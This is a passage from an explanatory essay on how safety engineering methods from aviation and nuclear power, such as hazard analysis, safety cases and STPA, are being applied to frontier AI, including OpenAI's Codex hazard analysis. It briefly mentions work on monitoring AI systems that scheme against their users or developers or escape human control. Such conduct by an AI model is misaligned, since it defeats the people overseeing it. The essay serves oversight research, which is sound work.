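# Safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power and other high-hazard industries in AI assurance

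## What safety engineers do, and what is different about AI

Safety engineers find how a system could cause harm, reduce that risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Their field developed around safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, refineries, railways and cars, whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. In recent years some safety engineers have begun to work on artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that these models already fit the standard definition of a safety-critical system in some settings. It is less clear whether methods built for aircraft and reactors suit these models.

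### Hazards, requirements and tolerable risk

An aircraft autopilot is a useful running example, taken from *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). In altitude-hold mode, the pilot picks a height and the autopilot keeps the aircraft within some range of it. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, a research institute in California, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Both were writing about the assurance of AI software by 1988.

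A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For example, an autopilot that pushes the nose down without a command puts the aircraft in a hazardous state. An alert crew may be able to recover at high altitude, but the aircraft may crash if this happens just after take-off. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Hazard analysis is the methodical search for hazards and their causes before they lead to an accident.

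Once engineers know the hazards, they write safety requirements, which are constraints that remove a hazard or make it rare enough. One requirement for the autopilot might be that no single fault can push the nose down further than the crew can correct. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that the design and the finished product meet the requirements, from validation, which shows that the requirements were the right ones. An autopilot can pass every verification test and still be dangerous if the engineers left out an important requirement.

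"Rare enough" needs a number, or at least a scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives one in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Failures with no effect on safety carry no limit. For the rest, the permitted frequency falls as the harm grows:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
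|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to fly reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

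The figure of one in a billion comes from a target of less than one accident caused by system failure in 10 million flight hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. If they share the allowance equally, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The FAA says that nobody should expect such a failure in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Its engineers do not accept a calculation alone as proof, and they also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

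Bloomfield and Rushby treat how much risk people should bear as a social and political question, which arithmetic cannot settle. The answer depends on who carries the risk and who benefits. People tolerate deaths on the road, for example, that they would not accept from airlines or railways. British safety regulation is based on the principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever owns the risk may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

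### From the environment to the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby condense the engineering of critical systems into eight steps.

1. Engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this covers the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people involved, who in this case are trained pilots and not the general public.
2. They state the system requirements, meaning the effects that the system is to have on its surroundings, such as holding altitude within a given range. How it will do so comes later.
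3. They carry out the hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. The uncommanded dive turns up here. Nuclear engineers bound the search with a "design basis", the worst events that a plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.
4. They write the safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and the layers of protection that must stand behind one another.
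5. They validate those requirements against the hazards. Remedies bring hazards of their own: a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail. So the engineers go round again until the list stops changing.
6. They write the specification, which describes how the system works. Anyone who notices a new danger while writing it sends the matter back up, and validation reopens.
7. They build the system and verify it, mostly by reviewing code, analysing the program text with software tools, and testing. A monitor that checks the system while it runs can supply part of the verification.
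8. They assemble the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The regulator or the operator uses it to decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

The safety case for the autopilot would start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe on this type of aircraft, divide that into claims about each hazard, and keep dividing those until every claim rests on a test result, an analysis or a review. It has to support a judgement of how safe the system is and a separate judgement of how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95 per cent confident that the autopilot will fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the assessment is wrong, and claiming a lower failure rate would not remove it.

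### Where the process fails

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the verification techniques are quite elementary and involve little mathematical proof. They trace the accidents to step 5, and through it to mistakes in describing the environment, stating the requirements or finding the hazards, or to failures in the organisations around the engineering.

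This claim makes more sense if it is limited to accidents that begin in the design of onboard systems, since aircraft also crash because of pilot error, poor maintenance and weather. The paper includes no list of accidents to check it against. Even the limited claim is partly close to true by definition, because if a system meets its requirements and the aircraft crashes anyway, somebody will conclude that the requirements were incomplete. The informative part is that checking software against its requirements has not been the weak point. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

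The MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, so the hazard is the same as in the autopilot example. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, in each accident one faulty sensor set off MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down, and the crew did not diagnose the problem as quickly as Boeing had assumed.

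That assumption about the crews mattered because the ban on single causes covers only catastrophic failures, and a failure's class depends on its effects, which depend in turn on what the pilots do. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this condition within four seconds, Courthouse News reported. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reported that six internal documents recorded this over several years and that Boeing did not tell the FAA, which had no rule requiring it to. A wrong description of the environment, which includes the pilots, was enough to put a deadly failure in too mild a class.

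International regulators who reviewed the certification found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. The remedy also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, because it changed a requirement. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA would not let the aircraft fly again until MCAS took data from two sensors. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can be expected to act on it in time.

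*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". The staff evidently saw a failure to meet requirements as well as a failure to write good ones. They rejected any single explanation and blamed Boeing's management and the FAA's oversight along with the engineering. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and the staff took that as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

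### What changes with AI

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby find that this disrupts steps 6 and 7. A conventional autopilot's software contains a rule that turns an altitude error into a movement of the controls. A reviewer can read the rule, compare it with the specification and work out what it will do in untested conditions. Training a neural network instead produces a very large set of numbers. Engineers can still specify what they want the network to do, but they have no detailed account of how it does it, so they have nothing to check its workings against line by line.

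The remaining option is testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby rate the confidence gained from such tests as very low. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours shows why, since a single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years, on average, to have one. Makers of ordinary flight software cannot establish that rate by testing alone either, so they combine tests with an understanding of the design. Engineers largely lack that understanding of a learned system.

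General-purpose models add another difficulty, affecting steps 1 to 5. A neural network that picks out runway markings for an autopilot is hard to verify, but its job and surroundings are known, so a hazard analysis can begin. The developer of a large language model does not know whether customers will use it to draft letters, advise patients or write control software for a chemical plant, and so cannot describe its environment or know where to look for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must do this analysis, and that model developers should ask which general claims about a model would help them most. They also suggest working through representative applications in detail, because studying only the worst imaginable cases misses small harms that become serious when they affect millions of people. Their criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks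 starts from the same point.

Tolerable risk is also harder to define for AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and combining likelihood with severity in the usual way would stop giving useful answers. To address this, they propose the British principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", but this only partly solves the problem. If the possible loss really has no limit, no finite cost of reducing its likelihood is grossly disproportionate, so developers following the principle could never stop. Someone still has to decide how much risk reduction is enough, and aviation set its numbers for tolerable risk after decades of accidents, which AI developers have not had and would not want.

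### The model and the system

Much of this depends on what engineers mean by a system. An AI model is the trained network by itself. The system also includes the software around it, the instructions and tools it receives, the people who use it, and whatever monitors or restrains it. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety is a property of the system in its setting. They point out that the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft. They would also count the way a company distributes updates as part of the system, and they cite the CrowdStrike crash as a reminder that it matters.

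If engineers cannot verify a complex component, they can add a guard, which is a simple, well-verified component that checks or overrides the complex one. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For an autopilot, the guard might be a small program that disconnects the autopilot whenever it commands too steep a descent. Operators of a nuclear reactor similarly use a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity to tell whether the core is within safe limits, without a detailed model of everything inside.

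In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted part and design the rest of the system to contain its mistakes. They recommend the second approach, and rank systems by how much of the work AI does. The driverless car is near the low end, with conventional engineering surrounding its learned components. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, rely more on AI, but engineers can still identify their hazards. At the high end, a general language model does nearly everything, sometimes with the power to operate a computer or book travel.

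The advice is most convincing at the driverless-car end. At the other end, the authors concede that correctness is hard to specify and check, and that the checker will probably need AI as well. Engineers also cannot count on two AI components to fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby make that point about all duplicated software, saying that a second, separately developed version almost certainly helps but that it is very difficult to show by how much. A guard for altitude can monitor a number, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a language model's advice is good across all the subjects people ask it about.

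### Two meanings of "safety"

Engineers and AI companies also use the word "safety" differently, which causes confusion. In the engineers' classical usage, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. A crash caused by a design error in the autopilot is a safety problem, while a crash caused by an intruder tampering with the autopilot is a security problem. Engineers have tried to join the two fields, but aviation practice still reflects the split. The FAA's system safety guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers.

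AI companies use "safety" to cover a much wider range of harms, from offensive answers to help with biological weapons. The weapons case fits neither classical category well, because a model that gives a malicious user accurate instructions has not broken down, and the user may not have damaged it. The danger comes from what the model can do when it works, as Bloomfield and Rushby note of language models in general. An engineer used to ranking failures, as the FAA's table does, also has to consider the harm an AI system can do when it works correctly for a malicious user, a hazard that hardly arises with an autopilot.

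### What the engineers bring

Safety engineers offer AI developers hazard analysis, safety cases and experience with regulation. Hazard analysis is a disciplined way to look for trouble before it happens. It includes a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what people are doing about it. Safety cases make a developer set out the whole argument that a system is safe, so that outsiders can challenge it. Feakins and colleagues write that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965 and that other industries followed. Safety engineers have also spent their careers dealing with regulators and accident inquiries, so they know how rules work in practice and how they can fail. In the MAX inquiry, the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve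 the industry it is meant to police.

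## Who has moved into AI assurance, and into which jobs

Few safety engineers have visibly moved into work on frontier AI. Nobody seems to have published a count, so the evidence comes from staff biographies, papers and job advertisements. It overrepresents critics of AI companies, who write in public, because engineers who join a company and write internal risk assessments may leave no public record. The people an employer hired may also differ from those it advertised for. Most of the evidence still suggests that AI organisations have adopted safety engineers' methods faster than they have recruited the engineers.

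### Three careers

Heidy Khlaaf audited software before moving into AI. According to the AI Now Institute, where she now works, she has a doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, and has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. The audits applied standards such as DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. She was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI (from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the institute) while the company was working out how to assess the risks of Codex, its coding tool.

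Khlaaf later ran the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, a security company. There she led the cybersecurity evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. She is now chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, and she objects to how AI developers sell their models for military use.

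A former ExxonMobil engineer moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025, describes the author's earlier career in reliability engineering and risk assessment, including work in refining and chemicals. Reliability engineers manage the long-term risk of equipment failing. The essay applies a refinery's way of ranking risks to AI and ends by calling for a halt. It is a public argument, and no developer commissioned it as an assessment.

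Simon Mylius is a UK Chartered Engineer who spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Simon Mylius*. In early 2025 he held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to frontier AI. STPA is a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in control loops. He presented it to AI safety researchers that March in a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), and published a study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), in June.

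Most of his work since then has been on incidents. At MIT FutureTech, a research group, he leads a project that classifies every report in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, severity and relevance to national security. He was also technical lead of the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches public sources for early signs of AI systems scheming against their users or developers. AISI funded the observatory, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ran it. He has founded a company, Arcola AI, to detect emerging harms by using several data sources at once. He told the Future of Life Institute that STPA, safety cases and incident investigation are "mature and proven, yet largely absent from frontier AI development".

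Of these three, only Khlaaf is known to have been employed by a frontier developer. The job lasted less than a year and ended more than five years ago.

### Employees, advisers, academics and critics

The routes overlap a good deal. Khlaaf, for example, has been an employee, an adviser and a critic. Besides her paid posts, she sits on SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, and belongs to a network of experts for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Mylius also advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents, according to the OECD profile *Simon Mylius*. Posts like these give an engineer some influence over definitions and reporting rules but no authority to delay a model's release.

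Outside advice can also come through a paper. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote theirs in response to a conference's call for submissions on how AI companies' safety frameworks could adopt best practices from other industries.

The academic route is probably the easiest for an engineer, since it requires no change of profession. The University of York has a long-established safety engineering group and now hosts a doctoral centre for safe AI systems, SAINTS, with money from the UK's public research funder. Feakins and colleagues all belong to it, and one of them, Phillip Morgan, works in the law school. Students there can train in safety engineering and AI together, which could matter more in the long run than the handful of mid-career moves.

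Simon Burton, who holds the chair of systems safety at the University of York, came from industry. He worked at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch before becoming scientific director for safety assurance at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany (University of York, *Professor Simon Burton*). His research covers autonomous and AI-based systems in general, so his move is evidence that engineers are taking up AI, but weaker evidence that they are taking up frontier models.

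Few people seem to be applying STPA to frontier AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper from a programme run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, also uses the method on AI. Its acknowledgements thank Mylius for sharing his experience with STPA and John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, for the use of pictures. One set of acknowledgements is weak evidence, but people who want to learn how to use STPA on an AI system seem to have few others to ask.

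### What employers ask for

AISI began recruiting for work on safety cases in 2024. It might have looked for someone who had written one in the nuclear industry. Instead, AISI advertised for a "Machine Learning Research Scientist", with a deadline of 29 September. It listed eight areas on which it would select candidates:

- research science
- knowledge of how frontier models are built
- knowledge of how they are trained
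- knowledge of AI safety research
- written communication
- verbal communication
- knowledge of safety cases or safety systems
- choosing research problems

An engineer from a reactor or an airframe manufacturer would have been a strong candidate for one of the eight jobs and a fair candidate for perhaps three more. The description of a good candidate began with machine learning research experience, followed by a comprehensive understanding of large language models, and did not include experience in a safety-critical industry.

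Constructing a safety argument and finding the holes in it is a separate skill from machine learning, and AISI could have advertised for both. Its decision not to is defensible. AISI told applicants that the field was still far from knowing how to write a detailed safety case for AI, and the job was to do the research that would make one possible. Much of the evidence in such a case would come from experiments on models, which a nuclear engineer cannot run. The advertisement also promised collaboration with outside experts.

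By 2026 the AI Security Institute had become somewhat more open to applicants from other fields. In its posting *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, which had a deadline of 8 March 2026, it sought people to model how AI agents could escape human control and what might prevent it. The first item on its list was experience of producing threat models, risk analyses or safety cases in AI safety, cybersecurity, national security "or another domain". Hands-on work with language models, previously on the main list, was now an advantage. The institute also asked for deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or research on AI alignment, which is about making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It described its criteria as examples and did not expect any one applicant to meet them all.

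A refinery engineer who had spent a year reading about alignment could reasonably have hoped to get the 2026 job, but would have had much less reason to hope for the 2024 one. The two advertisements were for different teams, though, so they do not show that AISI changed its mind about who should write safety cases.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has included safety-case work in jobs for people other than safety engineers. It listed "misalignment-risk safety cases" among the duties of an alignment research post for which every interview was held in the programming language Python. Its advertisement for a *Research operations specialist* listed safety cases as one of several preferred kinds of documentation experience, along with security disclosures and clinical reporting. This treats the safety case largely as a document to produce, whereas engineers would say that most of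 the value lies in the analysis that comes first. Other advertisements from AI companies list systems safety experience as optional, so an engineer's background has some value there, but it is seldom the main thing the employer wants.

Job titles and familiar phrases can mislead anyone counting the safety engineers who have moved into AI assurance. When Anthropic sought an infrastructure engineer with experience in "safety-critical domains", it gave fraud detection, content moderation and risk assessment as examples. An aircraft certifier would not use the term for any of these. The "risk engineering" in Anthropic's *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) is security work. Nuclear expertise is also in demand, but for preventing misuse rather than for reactor safety. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, including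 an analyst for "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" whose task is to stop users getting help with weapons.

Robotics companies have a reason to recruit differently, because their products can hit people. Rhoda AI, which builds general-purpose robots, advertised in June 2026 for a systems engineer dedicated to safety (*Senior System Engineer- AI Safety*, 2026). A single posting is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry recruits.

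### Methods without the engineers

The gap between adopting safety engineering's methods and hiring its engineers is clearest at OpenAI. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, adopted the safety case as an "aspirational north star" and cited its use in other safety-critical industries. But the outside help OpenAI has chosen comes from other fields. Bloomberg reported that its planned Frontier Risk Council would bring in experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first outside groups that would assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all AI research organisations.

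Those choices suit the questions the assessors have to answer, since judging whether a model is hiding its intentions takes people who study models. It is less clear why the list includes no organisation from an industry that has assessed dangerous operations for half a century. The list names only organisations, so some of their members may have worked in such an industry.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar complaint when he resigned in October 2026. He said the company had thrived by trial and error but that this was no longer enough (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted the layered backups and slow planning of a nuclear plant, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. The company replied that it was tightening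 security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson's account is useful evidence of how OpenAI works, but he worked on transparency and was describing the nuclear industry as an outsider.

Safety engineering methods can reach AI assurance without the engineers who usually apply them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a former AISI researcher recalls that the institute's 2024 work on loss of control took one of its starting diagrams from a book by Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor behind STPA. The diagram shows who controls whom in a hazardous industry, from the operators up to the legislature. The researcher found it useful for defining a vague subject, but admits to having no particular skill in choosing which systems to analyse. That is roughly what one would expect, because a book conveys a method's concepts more easily than the judgement engineers acquire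 over years of using them.

### Why the engineers are not "in the room"

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI risk, a practising systems safety engineer asked why such engineers are not "in the room". The engineer has designed safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failure sites and run experiments for court cases about liability, and also campaigns on the existential risk from AI. When the engineer approached some AI organisations, they met serious scepticism that systems safety could add anything to ordinary computer science.

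The author criticises both safety professionals and AI safety researchers. Many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume that their frameworks will carry over, and many will not accept that AI poses a serious risk at all. Many AI safety researchers correctly see that the frameworks do not carry over cleanly, but then discard everything the engineers know about assurance and governance. The author believes the two groups often describe the same failure in different words. For example, engineers who write requirements for a robot ask what would go wrong if the robot followed them in the narrowest and least helpful way. AI researchers call that behaviour specification gaming. The author concedes that safety cases will not solve alignment.

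The forum page shows a score of 4 and no comments. Aryeh Englander had also received little response six years earlier. In *Talk*, Englander (2020) told readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, that they were overlooking closely related work by safety engineers and specialists in testing autonomous systems. Englander described that community as much larger and better established than AI safety. The only reply was friendly and addressed a technical point about machine learning.

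Some safety engineers have themselves questioned whether their profession is equipped for AI work. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (2024), a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, the writer estimated that "maybe one, maybe two" of the people they knew working on an AI-related standard had any experience of AI before they started. The writer compared this to giving advice on building compilers without knowing how to parse a language. In *AI safety navigating the expanding landscape of potential harms*, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked readers of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter whether their profession could realistically expand to cover the moral, social and economic harms of AI.

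Khlaaf's work at OpenAI and AISI's work on safety cases both use the engineers' methods, so the forum post goes too far in suggesting that AI safety makes no meaningful use of them. Its complaint about the shortage of engineers is better founded. Neither AISI nor the AI companies publish their applicants' backgrounds, so it is unclear how much of the shortage comes from employers who do not want safety engineers and how much from engineers who do not apply.

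## OpenAI's Codex hazard analysis and its author's later criticism of AI companies

During her months at OpenAI, Heidy Khlaaf led a hazard analysis of Codex, an early code-writing model. OpenAI had built Codex by further training a GPT language model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Customers used it through GitHub's Copilot assistant, which completes code as a programmer types, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, about a year after Khlaaf left OpenAI. They kept most of the traditional procedure but changed the order of the work and the definition of harm.

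### Measuring capabilities first

Hazard analysis normally starts from a system that the engineers roughly understand. They know what an autopilot can do and how it usually fails, and they use that knowledge to look for hazards. Nobody knew this about Codex, so without testing its capabilities first, Khlaaf and colleagues had little basis for judging how likely a hazard was, though they concede that this order may seem counter-intuitive. For instance, whether someone might use Codex to build a weapons system depends on whether Codex can write that kind of software.

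The team wanted to know how demanding a request Codex could satisfy. Existing measures did not help much because they describe finished code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, which gives a rough idea of how many bugs to expect, and algorithmic complexity describes how running time grows with input size. The team instead took the properties that specialists use to grade formal specifications, which describe software in mathematical language, and applied them to requests in ordinary English.

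| Attribute | What the code has to get right | How Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Linked variables | Several values that depend on one another | Encouraging with two or three, poor with four or more |
| Reasoning over time | A bad state never occurs, or the program eventually finishes | Fairly good on short, narrow requests, poor on complex and unusual ones |
| Concurrency | Several processes run at once without interfering with one another | No correct solutions |
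| Nondeterminism | Results that vary between runs, as with random numbers | Good on small tasks, useful for routine parts of machine learning code |
| Information flow | Secret data does not leak to users without clearance | Lacked the building blocks |
| High-level specification | A whole architecture worked out from a statement of purpose | Mostly limited to one function or module |

One important word in a request often determined whether Codex answered correctly, and Codex sometimes called functions that did not exist. An expert had to interpret and classify the outputs by hand, which the paper describes as a present limitation of the evaluation.

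Later models have outscored Codex on every line of the table, but the scores are still useful for understanding the method, because the team used them to estimate how likely each hazard was.

### Rating the harm

The team looked for hazards in six areas: applications of the model, alignment (here, whether the model does what its user intends), product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and effects on the economy and environment. The team compared this to a preliminary system hazard analysis, which is an early search for hazards across a whole system and its parts.

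Khlaaf and colleagues judged that the standard definitions of severity did not cover what language models can do, so they defined four kinds of loss. The first is direct harm, which covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and violations of human rights. The second is incitement, manipulation and radicalisation. The third is discriminatory harm, such as when a loan system treats some applicants unfairly without its managers noticing. The fourth is "consequential error", in which the model misleads people into judgements that make their lives worse, which excludes trivial errors such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

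They sorted these losses into four severity categories. Catastrophic harm includes death, permanent total disability and direct harm. Critical harm includes consequential errors that affect many people, and major harm includes errors that affect a few. Minor harm leaves no long-term damage.

These definitions let an engineer record harms that an aviation table would miss, but they also make the severity scale less precise. Read literally, the table puts direct harm in the top category with death, and one of the paper's examples of direct harm is abusive text that makes somebody suffer.

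For probability, the team used five levels from the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E. The team often had no numerical probabilities, so it estimated the level from the capability tests. It also considered whether a harm would fall mainly on one group of people. Severity and probability together gave each hazard an index, such as 2B, and the index determined what should happen next:

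| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
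| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

An unacceptable rating meant stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. With an undesirable rating, upper management decided whether to accept the risk.

### Two hazards in the table

In one hazard the team analyzed, a programmer using Copilot to improve an existing program enters code with a subtle bug. Codex continues the code in the same manner and adds more defects. The programmer accepts the suggestion, and the finished software exposes its users' private data. The team classified this hazard as an alignment problem because the programmer wanted working code, and rated it 2B (critical and probable), which made it unacceptable.

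The team proposed using analysis tools to check the suggested code for known weaknesses, training the model further to block malicious suggestions, and warning users about its limits in the documentation. Red-teaming and human evaluation would verify that these controls worked. The team expected the controls to lower the rating to 2C, since bugs would slip through less often but do as much damage as before.

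That change of one letter moves the hazard from "stop operations" to "ask upper management". This is a large change to base on an estimate, and "A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" describes how far each control reduces the index as an open question. It presents the table as a simplified illustration, so OpenAI's internal version may have been based on more evidence.

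Another row concerns a malicious group using Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. It proposed limiting how many requests a user could make and how many helper functions Codex would generate, and revised the rating to 3E. The lower severity is puzzling, because slowing the supply of weapons code does not make the weapon less deadly. The change also makes no practical difference, since the table treats 1E and 3E alike.

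This row was rated E because Codex was too weak to help, and the risk was acceptable only while that remained true. A model good enough to make the event "remote" would change the rating to undesirable, and one that made it "occasional" would change it to unacceptable. The team therefore called for continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities as long as the product was in use.

### Priorities and remedies

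The analysis emphasised hazards from applications, because the effects of deploying them were the most uncertain. These hazards included biased code, insecure code, help with dangerous technologies, and cheaper disinformation and surveillance. The team was also concerned about solutions that looked correct but did not do what the user wanted, and about programmers trusting the model so much that they stopped checking, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Legal liability for copied code, export controls and the loss of programming jobs were lower on the list.

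OpenAI could apply some of the remedies immediately by limiting the rate of requests, filtering harmful outputs, highlighting generated code, and adding delays that encourage users to read a suggestion before accepting it. The team also suggested that Codex wait for clearer evidence of what a user meant before completing words with social significance. For example, Codex can reasonably complete "fem" as "female", but "f" may be too little evidence.

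Other remedies needed research. Developers could redesign the model so that its output followed the programming language's grammar and was easier for existing tools to check. They could also remove certain code libraries from the training data, or train the model to ask about unclear parts of a request. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended choosing among these options by the British "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, and did not rank them.

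### Borrowed words

Khlaaf has since argued that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without its substance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) calls this "safety revisionism" and accuses both AI companies and organisations in the AI safety movement of it. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI.

Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found probabilistic risk analysis. In this tradition, risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and let others decide how much was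 acceptable. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

A safety case is an argument that a system meets a threshold that has already been set. Industrial standards, for example, grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed; at the strictest level, they may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case", which reverses the order. DeepMind may have meant only that a model needs stronger protection in some settings than in others. But if the phrase is taken literally, a company could choose its target after seeing what it could achieve.

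They have a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for something closer to what engineers call stress testing. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Khlaaf and Myers West hold that safety depends on the particular use, so they doubt that general tests of a model can show that it is safe for military use. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the system meets military standards when nobody has shown that it does.

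The change of meaning may also have made safety easier to dismiss. Khlaaf and Myers West quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future but that building things such as "reliable power plants" would. Making power plants reliable is traditionally part of safety engineers' work. Vance's remark shows that "safety" has lost that meaning for at least one powerful politician, though AI companies may not be the only reason.

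Khlaaf objects to companies that use capability tests, alignment and red-teaming in place of a hazard analysis. The Codex analysis included all three, but as parts of a hazard analysis for a specific product, and the 2025 paper cites that work as a constructive use of capability tests. Her criticism is harder to reconcile with the way the Codex analysis handled the acceptance of risk. In the Codex table, OpenAI's upper management decided whether to accept an undesirable risk, and no public body had set the boundary between 2B and 2C. By Khlaaf's later standard, her own analysis lacked a legitimate threshold, though an engineer inside a company could hardly have supplied one.

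### Nuclear licensing

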